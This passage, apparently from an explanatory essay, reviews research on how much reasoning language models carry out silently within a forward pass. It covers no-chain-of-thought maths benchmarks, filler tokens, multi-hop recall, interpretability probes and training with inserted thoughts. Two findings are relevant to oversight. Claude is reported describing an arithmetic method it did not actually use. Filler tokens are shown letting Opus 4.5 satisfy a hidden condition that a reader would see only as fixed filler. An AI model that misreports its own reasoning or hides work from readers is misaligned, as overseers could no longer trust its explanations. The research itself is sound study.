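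Some designs allow much greater depth between readable tokens. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines a Google model that fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times. Each revision passes lists of numbers, as well as tokens, to the next. If nobody can read those lists, the model's depth is at most 608,016, compared with 21,235 for the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on. If the lists are readable, the figure falls to 23,571. Engels and colleagues found that they could reduce the lists to a few likely tokens at each position without hurting performance, which favours the lower figure.

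The order of a text also matters less for such a model, because it can draft an explanation and then change the answer that comes before it. A conclusion stated first therefore doesn't have to come from a single pass.

### Mathematics without written steps

Greenblatt measured how much ordinary models work out in practice. He gave them ten solved examples and told them to answer immediately with just a number. For Anthropic's Claude models, he also began the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for reasoning. He tested the models on 3,000 expressions like the one above, each with five to seven operations, and on 907 mostly easy problems from school mathematics competitions.

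Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, got about 46% of the expressions and 45.2% of the competition problems right. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the competition problems, about twice as many.

Weaker models did far worse. Claude 3 Haiku solved 9.7% of the competition problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20.2% and Claude Opus 4 solved 37.0%. On a sample of the expressions, GPT-3.5 scored 6.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2%.

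To express this as human effort, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each competition problem would take a strong high-school student who had qualified for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. When the prompt repeated each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems it had rated at three to four minutes. This matches Greenblatt's estimate that the model succeeds half the time on problems that would take such a student about three and a half minutes.

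The estimate is rough, since no students took part and the same model both rated and answered the problems. A student also spends much of those minutes on arithmetic that a network may do quickly. Two of the problems show that the minutes are a poor measure of the work involved. One is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, and the next has three, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105. Opus 4.5 got this right, perhaps partly because counting pairs is a standard exercise. The other is to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11, which Opus 4.5 got wrong. The quickest way is to check which of the nine possible first digits have a suitable middle digit, and eight of them do.

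Memorisation probably doesn't explain the overall result. Greenblatt first tried problems from better-known competitions but rejected them because Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of them, however hard they were. On the set he used, harder problems had lower success rates. He thinks most of these problems were in the training text, but usually without the answer beside them.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports more recent results. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, got 90.6%. The small networks in the previous section got fewer than 1% right after training on the same kind of problem with answers but no intermediate steps.

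These scores are good evidence for the fifth claim, that a forward pass has room for a derivation. They are weaker evidence that conclusion-first text taught the models to carry it out, because the models had also learned from worked solutions and their developers had trained them further after next-token prediction.

General-knowledge questions seem to need even less room. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), three models limited to 32 tokens correctly answered 68% to 95% of multiple-choice questions on school science and other subjects. A simple explanation is that the models mostly had to recall facts. The paper instead attributes the result to the tasks belonging to a class that shallow circuits can solve. But that class is defined by how the computation a problem requires grows with the size of its input, and a science exam question has a fixed size. The 32-token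 limit also left room for brief written reasoning.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

If a network can use earlier tokens for parallel work, extra tokens might help even when they add no information. Researchers call these filler tokens. Wei and colleagues tried rows of dots in 2022 and found that they made little difference, but Greenblatt found that filler does help more recent models. He added a count from 1 to 300 after the problem, or repeated the problem. The table shows accuracy on the competition problems.

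| Model | Problem once | Problem five times | Count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.7% | 10.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.3% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

Opus 4.5's gain of six points means it solved about 54 more problems. Greenblatt estimates that repeats typically let capable models handle problems that take people about 1.3 times as long. On the arithmetic expressions, ten repeats raised Opus 4.5's score by 13 points.

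Repeating a problem may help a model more than counting does, because every token in the second copy can draw on the whole problem. In the first copy, the computation at the early tokens can't use the later ones. This would fit the results for Gemini 3 Pro, whose score on the expressions rose from 53.2% to 68.3% with repeats but fell to 31.8% with counting. The fall may have another cause, though, since a long count can distract a model from the task.

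Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with 17 kinds of filler, including animal names, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers. The largest gain was 13 points, but the best filler varied by model and task. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples were the most helpful when it had ten.

Their other experiments cast doubt on the idea that filler helps simply by adding places to compute. In one, they prevented the filler tokens from attending to anything before them, including the multiplication problem, and the gain remained when the prompt contained no solved examples. The network can't have been working on the problem at those tokens, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how attention spread over the text.

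In another experiment, filler did seem to support extra work. Claude Opus 4.5 had to solve a main problem while making its output satisfy a hidden condition on remainders. With filler, it could do both without losing accuracy on the main problem. A reader would have seen only the fixed filler and an answer.

Conclusion-first text has something like filler of its own. A finding in an abstract often begins "We found that", and an answer may begin "The answer is". These words give the network a few more forward passes before the first informative word. They probably help only a little, since even counting to 30 raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems by less than four points. An abstract's earlier description of methods gives the network far more tokens at which to prepare a prediction.

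### Combining facts without writing them down

Many conclusions in ordinary text depend on two or three facts and no arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, uses questions of this kind, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can recall that she was born in 1984 and that the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles. But it can also answer "the United States" because texts often mention that country alongside the actress, or because it is a common answer to questions about the Olympics. To reduce these shortcuts, the researchers left out questions if the answer might have appeared in the training text together with the name in the question.

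*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts to rule out shortcuts, then asked questions that required two steps. Without writing out the steps, the models could not combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

The difference fits the explanation from smaller networks, which could use a fact as a second step only if they had already done so in training. A well-known fact appears in many contexts during training, but an invented one appears only as a statement on its own. The successes still matter more for the argument, because one of the facts was new. The model can't have memorised the combination, so it must have connected the two facts internally.

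Earlier measurements suggest that open models are weaker at the second step. There was strong evidence that the models recalled the first fact, but only moderate evidence that they then used it to recall the second. Larger models were better at the first step but hardly any better at the second.

Some of this may be changing. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on questions that require chaining several facts, in informal tests with hand-picked questions and reasoning switched off. It still missed some of the hardest questions, and it may have answered a few without working through every step.

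Greater depth is one possible reason for the improvement. Press reports suggest that Astra may be a looped network, which runs some of its layers several times before each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models OpenAI released just before it, if those were shallower than GPT-4. Better training on such questions could also explain the improvement.

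### What researchers see inside

A correct answer to a two-step question doesn't show whether a model worked out the intermediate step. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found that the model represented Texas internally and used this to reach Austin. When they replaced its representation of Texas with that of California, it answered Sacramento. This is direct evidence that a model trained on ordinary text worked through both steps before writing its answer.

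The same researchers studied how the model added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

This method suits plain digit order because a network that combines the two paths produces the leading digit at the same time as the last one, without passing a carry from column to column. It also resembles what Zhao and colleagues saw in their small networks, which estimated the total more and more closely during training. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, as taught in school, which is a plausible method but not the one the network had used.

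Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for the opposite kind of evidence, that a model already encodes its final answer before it writes out its reasoning. They trained probes, which are small added networks, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity at each token of its chain of thought. They used 12 tasks and two models, one of which they had trained specifically on those tasks.

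One task was to decide whether a certain digit appears an odd or an even number of times in a sequence. As the specially trained model counted through the sequence, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about one half until the last digit. The probability was 0.51 with one digit left to count and 0.97 right after it. That digit was already in the question, so a network that computed even one step ahead would have worked out the answer before counting it.

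On general-knowledge and common-sense questions, the probe could often detect a rough answer from the first few tokens. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret this early answer as an impression based on familiar patterns, because it was less accurate than the answer the model gave after reasoning. They conclude that these models mostly plan one or two steps ahead.

However, a model that is about to write out its steps has little need to do them all in advance. When Qwen3-32B had to answer without writing out steps, it was more accurate than the best early probe on almost every task. The probe may have missed something, or the model may compute more internally when it can't write the steps first. It can't do so when predicting a conclusion-first text, so the early probes may understate how much it works out in that case.

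Direct answers were about as accurate as guessing on the odd-or-even task. Xu, Yu and colleagues connect this to the theoretical limits on a forward pass, but those limits don't rule out solving the task in one pass. A network can combine the digits in pairs, as with the sum of eight numbers. For 64 digits this would take six rounds, and Qwen3-32B has 64 layers. Researchers have also set the weights of a small network by hand so that it solves the task exactly.

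Learning is the more likely obstacle. A network that has counted every digit but one does no better than chance, so a half-learned method does not reduce the loss. The path-finding puzzle had the same problem.

Baherwani and colleagues also used probes, on tokens that contain no reasoning. Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a short piece of code after reading filler, which was either animal names or Fibonacci numbers. From the fifteenth of the model's 94 layers onwards, the probes predicted the correct answer better from its activity at the animal names, which also improved its answers more. Copying the activity in the first 30 or so layers from one kind of filler to the other transferred over 90% of the difference in performance. Information about the answer therefore builds up at the filler tokens, although a probe can find information that the network never uses.

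### Which conclusions are within reach

Current models can easily work out "Thursday" before they start their answer, because finding the remainder and counting on two days are each shorter than the work they do in a four-digit multiplication. They can also work out many short sums and the answers to questions on question sites that depend on one or two familiar facts. A problem that takes a good student several minutes is near the limit that Greenblatt measured for Opus 4.5, though that limit may have changed since.

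Court decisions vary more in how many steps of reasoning they require. Applying a well-known rule to facts that match it may take only one or two. Weighing several precedents against one another takes more, and a prediction based on how the court usually rules may then be as good as anything the network can derive in one pass.

The length of a theorem's proof is an unreliable guide to how much a model must work out to predict the conclusion, because the model doesn't have to prove it. For example, when divided by 8, the square of an odd number leaves a remainder of 1. The wording implies that the remainder is the same for every odd number, so one example is enough to find it. Squaring 1 gives 1, which leaves a remainder of 1, and this takes one step where the proof takes three or four.

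Small cases can reveal the conclusion of a deep theorem. A network that had never read about Fermat's last theorem might try a few small numbers, find that none work, and guess that the equation has no solutions, without any of the proof. Testing cases is still reasoning, of the kind people use to form conjectures. If a theorem's conclusion doesn't show up in small cases, or even the smallest cases take large calculations, the network can only recall the conclusion or guess it from what mathematicians usually prove.

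Depth doesn't help when the text lacks the necessary information, as with the exact figures in most abstracts. For an experiment, silent derivation can at most help predict the direction and rough size of the result, when the methods and general knowledge favour one outcome. The code changes in Bansal's study are an intermediate case, because the program and the data determine the score, but only through millions of small calculations, far too many in a row for one pass.

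### Search or a set of routines

The strongest version of the sixth claim is that a network learns a general internal search. Limited depth doesn't rule this out. For example, to find which two primes multiply to 2,021, a network could test all 14 primes below 45 as divisors at the same time. This takes barely more sequential steps than testing one, so a wide network with few layers suits a search with many candidates and a short test for each.

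The methods researchers have found so far look specialised. Claude's method for 36 + 59 works for addition and has no obvious use elsewhere. Getting from Dallas to Austin takes two lookups, Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin, with no sign that the network produced other capitals and rejected them. The path-finding networks worked backwards from the goal, but each step had only one possible result, so there were no alternatives to search.

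The models' uneven abilities suggest the same. Without writing out steps, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit multiplications right, but almost none of the expressions with five to seven nested operations. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes many more single-digit operations than evaluating one of those expressions, though most of them can be done in parallel. A network with a general ability to calculate internally would probably have solved more of the nested expressions, so Qwen seems to have learned multiplication as a separate skill.

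Opus 4.5's competition results are harder to explain this way. The problems covered geometry, counting, probability and sports leagues, and many required the model to recognise the type of problem, set up a calculation and carry it out. A large collection of routines could do this if the network could also choose between them and pass the result of one to the next. That would be more general than any single routine but would not amount to search. Greenblatt says his results don't show whether repeats and filler help with anything besides arithmetic.

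A test could distinguish between these possibilities by varying the number of candidates while keeping the length of the chain fixed. The questions could be about prime factors, with numbers too large and too many for a model to have memorised. If the network tests candidates side by side, its accuracy should stay steady as the number of possible factors grows, until there are more than its width allows it to test at once. Researchers could then look for the rejected candidates in the network's internal activity, as Anthropic's researchers looked for Texas.

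## Adding the missing reasoning to training text

When reaching a conclusion takes more steps than a network can do in one pass, a developer can change the training text instead of the network. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed result of longer thinking. Writers leave out background knowledge and steps that seem obvious to them, or put the steps after the conclusion. Developers can therefore train a model to write the missing steps just before the words they lead to.

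Here is the conclusion-first version of the Tuesday problem with a thought inserted, in italics:

> What day of the week comes 100 days after a Tuesday? *Dividing 100 by 7 leaves 2, and two days after Tuesday is Thursday.* **Thursday**. Fourteen weeks make 98 days, and the two days left over lead from Tuesday to Thursday.

The writer's own words stay in the same order, but the network can now copy the bold word from the thought. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) points out that an ideal predictor would gain nothing from this.

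How well the method works depends on what the model writing the thought can read. If it has only the question, it may reach the wrong day. If it also has the answer, it may simply write "Thursday", which makes the next prediction trivial, or invent an argument to justify that answer.

### Thoughts written without the answer

Zelikman and colleagues use the first approach. Their model reads ordinary web text and writes several short thoughts after every token, each based only on the text up to that point. It then predicts the real continuation with and without each thought, and a small added network sets the weight of each prediction.

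The training signal is how much a thought helps compared with the other thoughts at the same point. For a thought *T*,

$$r(T) = \log_2 p(\text{next tokens} \mid \text{text}, T) - \text{average of this quantity over all thoughts}$$

Suppose the model writes two thoughts after the Tuesday question. With the first, it gives "Thursday" a probability of 80%, and with the second, 20%. The first thought scores two bits higher, so its reward is +1 and the second's is −1. Training then makes the first thought more likely. Zelikman and colleagues ignored negative rewards because this made training more stable. The reward covers several upcoming tokens, since a useful thought may help the model predict what a sentence will say but not its exact next word.

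After this training on mathematical web pages, Mistral 7B, an open model, improved from 5.9% to 10.9% on the GSM8K word problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Training on general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The model still wrote hidden thoughts while answering, so the scores don't measure how well it reasons without writing out steps, although Zelikman and colleagues call the answers direct.

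In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) allowed much longer thoughts and used a stricter reward. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already write long chains of thought, and trained it on the text of 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. A smaller model first picked out the positions where the next token was hard to predict, and training skipped the rest. At each remaining position, the model wrote eight chains of thought, each ending in a prediction. The reward was 1 if the prediction matched the real text and 0 if it didn't.

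The table shows how often the model predicted the next token correctly in solutions it had not trained on. Even the "easy" group leaves out the most predictable tokens.

| Tokens | No reasoning | Reasoning, before training | Reasoning, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.6% | 3.3% | 45.1% |
| Medium | 29.5% | 1.7% | 33.6% |
| Hard | 20.4% | 1.4% | 23.8% |

Before training, reasoning made the model's predictions much worse, perhaps because the model tried to solve the problem instead of guessing how someone else had worded the solution. After training, the model scored three to four points higher with reasoning than the original model did when predicting directly. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with how people write such solutions. The comparison doesn't show how much, because it doesn't include a model trained to predict the same text directly.

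The method also takes a lot of compute. In 1,000 training steps, the model trained on roughly 256,000 positions and generated about two million chains of thought. Ordinary training needs only one forward pass per token to get a training signal.

*RLP* (2025) also rewards reasoning before prediction, with a signal that needs no outside checker. The method is meant for any text, including web pages and academic papers.

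Hiding the answer prevents the model from copying it, but the model can still reach it by luck. A thought that arrives at Thursday through bad arithmetic gets the same reward as a correct derivation. Wen and colleagues suspected the same problem in their forecasting study.

### Thoughts written with the answer in view

Ruan and colleagues let the model that writes the thoughts read the passage they lead to. They treat the thought as a latent variable, something that helped produce the text but does not appear in it. If *C* is the earlier text, *X* the next passage and *Z* a possible thought, then

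$$p(X \mid C) = \sum_Z p(Z \mid C)\, p(X \mid Z, C)$$

The sum covers every thought *Z* that could have come between *X* and *C*. There are too many to add up, so a second distribution, *q*(*Z* | *X*, *C*), proposes thoughts that would make sense of the passage.

In their first experiment, Ruan and colleagues divided mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences and asked GPT-4o-mini to write a "thought" for each one, supplying the background knowledge and reasoning behind it. They then trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the pages and thoughts together. They placed each thought before or after its passage at random, with equal probability, so TinyLlama learned both to write a thought before continuing the text and to infer the thought behind a passage it had just read.

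The table compares this method with others that also train on 8 billion tokens. All but the second started from the same 480 million tokens of web text. MATH is a set of competition math problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of new pages | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

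Adding the thoughts helped TinyLlama more than training on almost 17 times as much original text. But GPT-4o-mini, a much stronger model, wrote both the thoughts and the paraphrases, so TinyLlama was also learning from GPT-4o-mini in both cases. The six-point lead of the thoughts over the paraphrases on MATH is therefore a better measure of what the method adds. All the models wrote out their reasoning during these tests, so the scores don't measure how well they answer directly.

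One published example shows how a thought can reveal the text that follows it. In a page on principal component analysis, a way of finding the directions in which data vary most, a heading introduces "data decentralization" as the first step. The thought inserted before that heading begins with the word "Decentralization", so a network can copy this unusual word from the thought into the heading.

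The network can copy the answer from the added thought, but it also has to predict the thought, so some of the difficulty remains. The loss is spread over smaller steps if the thought works towards the answer, unless it opens with the answer. In that case the thought is also conclusion-first text, and the loss moves from the passage to the thought's first few words.

To let the model improve on its own thoughts, Ruan and colleagues use this cost to choose between them. After some initial training on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, TinyLlama reads each passage and proposes four thoughts for it. Each gets the weight

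$$w = \frac{p(Z \mid C)\, p(X \mid Z, C)}{q(Z \mid X, C)}$$

and the procedure picks one at random, in proportion to the weights. A new model trains on the passages with the chosen thoughts, writes better thoughts in turn, and the cycle repeats.

The weight is high if the thought makes the passage likely and the model might well have written that thought without seeing the passage. Suppose that when the answer is hidden, a model does the arithmetic in the Tuesday problem 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the seven days at random. When it can see the answer, it always names Thursday if it skips the arithmetic. For simplicity, assume that doing the arithmetic and simply naming Thursday both make the answer "Thursday" certain.

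| Thought | Probability, answer hidden | Probability, answer in view | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is Thursday." | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1/7 |
| Works out the remainder | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

If the model proposes one derivation and one thought that gives away the answer, the procedure picks the derivation seven times out of eight. The average weight, 0.7 × 1/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, equals the probability that the model would have reached Thursday with the answer hidden. A thought that gives away the answer therefore can't make the model look like a better predictor than it is.

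The same weights help against rationalisation. A model that has read that GPT-4 "matched" the human experts can explain why, but it could have explained just as fluently why GPT-4 fell short. If the result were hidden, the model would divide its probability between the two arguments, so each gets a lower weight. Weighting doesn't filter out an unsound argument that the model would also have written without the result, as long as the argument happens to predict the text. The first experiment lacked this protection because it used GPT-4o-mini's thoughts without weighting them.

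TinyLlama's accuracy on MATH rose over three rounds of this procedure, and considering more thoughts per passage improved the results. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from round to round. Ruan and colleagues suggest that training on so much mathematical text had weakened the model's grasp of ordinary language. The decline disappeared when they fine-tuned the models on problems similar to those in GSM8K.

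### Which words the thoughts help predict

If a written thought lowers the loss on a word, the network was not extracting all the available information from the earlier text in a single pass. Comparing predictions with and without thoughts could therefore show where the network does not fully work out the reasoning without writing it down.

Zelikman and colleagues found little improvement on average. The generated thoughts left most tokens unaffected but made a small fraction of the hard ones much easier to predict. They plot this distribution but don't say what percentage of tokens gained nothing. A token may gain nothing because the network has already worked it out, because it needs no working out, or because nothing in the text could predict it. The thoughts were only a few words long, so longer ones might have helped with some of those tokens.

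The gains were often on words that required recalling something relevant. For example, a thought could help the model predict which theorem a proof would use, or how its next step would begin. A proof step is part of the reasoning, so these gains don't show that thoughts mainly help with conclusions.

One of their examples comes from a text that states its conclusion first. Someone asks what magnesium and nitrogen form when they react, and the reply gives the formula of magnesium nitride and then an explanation. The helpful thought comes in the middle of the explanation, after the answer has been given. It recalls the reaction, which makes it easier to predict that the next step is to heat the metal. In another example, the thought describes one part of a proof as "more difficult" just before the text calls it the "trickiest for students", which is closer to drafting the sentence than to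 deriving a conclusion.

Dong and colleagues sorted tokens into three groups by how uncertain the model was about them, and the gains were similar in each, at 3.5, 4.1 and 3.3 points. But uncertainty is a poor way to find conclusions. In one of their examples, a lesson on the length of vectors, the model's candidates for the word after "we can go over some" include "examples", "steps" and "methods". That word is hard to predict only because the writer had several equally good ways to continue.

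Neither analysis separates conclusions from other hard words. Ruan and colleagues report losses averaged over whole texts, so their results can't separate them either. An experimenter could mark the words that state results in a set of abstracts, such as "matched" in the one about GPT-4, and measure the gain on those words separately from the gain on exact figures and choice of phrasing.

### Predicting without the thoughts

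Inserted thoughts could weaken the training pressure on a network to derive conclusions internally. When the thought in the Tuesday problem already ends in "Thursday", the network gains nothing from doing the arithmetic before it starts to write. But the thought also trains the network on the individual steps, which it might later combine internally. To find out which effect is stronger, experimenters have to test the network without the thoughts.

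In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models on web pages with thoughts inserted and tested them on ordinary pages without any. They started with 164,000 pages, or about 200 million tokens, and trained models with 300 million parameters from scratch. At up to 32 evenly spaced points in each page, a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the text on both sides and wrote a thought connecting them. With 32 thoughts averaging 424 tokens each, a typical page of 1,243 tokens grows to about twelve times its length, with a thought about every 38 tokens of the original. The small models trained on a mixture of these long documents and the plain pages.

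They also tried adding 32 paraphrases of each page, either as separate documents or joined to the original in one long document. Data efficiency here means how many times as much real text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss.

| Added to the real pages | Data efficiency | Gain on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate paraphrases | 1.48 | 5% |
| Paraphrases joined to the original | 1.64 | 6% |
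| Inserted thoughts | 1.80 | 9% |

Separate paraphrases reduced the loss by about 0.2 bits per token, and inserted thoughts reduced it by about 0.1 bits more. The test text contained no inserted thoughts, so leaked answers can't explain the extra reduction. Training on the thoughts must have changed what the network computes when it reads plain text.

It's less clear that the added thoughts taught the model to reason. Joining paraphrases together, which adds no reasoning, produced half of the thoughts' extra gain in data efficiency over separate paraphrases. The thoughts also supply background knowledge from a larger model trained on far more text. Kim and colleagues doubt that this knowledge explains the whole gain, because a student model five times the size of the first gained even more from the same documents. This is encouraging, but the bigger student had also trained on only 200 million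 tokens of real text, so it still had many facts to learn.

Kim and colleagues note that the earlier experiments on mathematical pages did not show that inserted thoughts lower the loss. Ruan and colleagues did measure a falling loss on plain text from one round of self-generated thoughts to the next, but this shows only that later thoughts were better than earlier ones. The results may differ because Kim's models kept training on plain pages, where they still had to predict every conclusion without inserted thoughts.

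When the documents were joined, putting the original page after its paraphrases worked slightly better than putting it first. The paraphrases are shorter and less detailed, so this order resembles an abstract followed by its paper. Kim and colleagues suggest that the network learns more from filling in details than from leaving them out, and compare this with the chess games that began with the final position.

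Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) test direct answers more explicitly in *Fast Quiet-STaR*. They first trained models to write thoughts of 16 tokens, then shortened the thoughts to 12 and 8 tokens, and finally trained the models to predict without thoughts. A similar gradual removal of steps taught a small network to multiply nine-digit numbers, but here the training text was ordinary mathematical web pages. The table gives the models' scores without thoughts before and after all of this training.

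| Test | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 45.9 → 55.0 | 70.1 → 74.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 41.6 → 50.1 | 60.7 → 65.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.4 → 49.2 | 52.4 → 60.3 |
| GSM8K | 4.9 → 9.6 | 11.6 → 16.5 |

Practice with thoughts seems to have helped, since Mistral did worse when Huang and colleagues applied only the final stage to the original model. When they trained it with 16-token thoughts but skipped the shorter ones, it averaged 35.8, compared with 41.0 for the full procedure and 32.0 for the original model.

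These scores measure how much probability the model assigns to the right answer compared with the other options, not how often it answers correctly, so a model can improve just by becoming more confident in answers it already preferred. PIQA questions have two options, and Mistral's first score was below the 50 it would get by treating them equally, so part of its gain probably came from learning how the test presents its options. The whole procedure used only about half a million tokens of text, which is very little for learning new methods of derivation but could be enough to bring out abilities the model already had.

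It is also uncertain how the final stage worked. Huang and colleagues describe it as teaching the model to make the same predictions without thoughts that it used to make with them. But their published formula raises the probability of the real next token where the model already predicts it better without a thought, and lowers it where the model predicts it worse without one. This is the opposite of what they describe, so the formula may contain a sign error.

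The same training also raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.3% to 52.4% when it wrote out its steps and took a majority vote over six attempts. Without written steps, it still scored only 9.6% on those problems.
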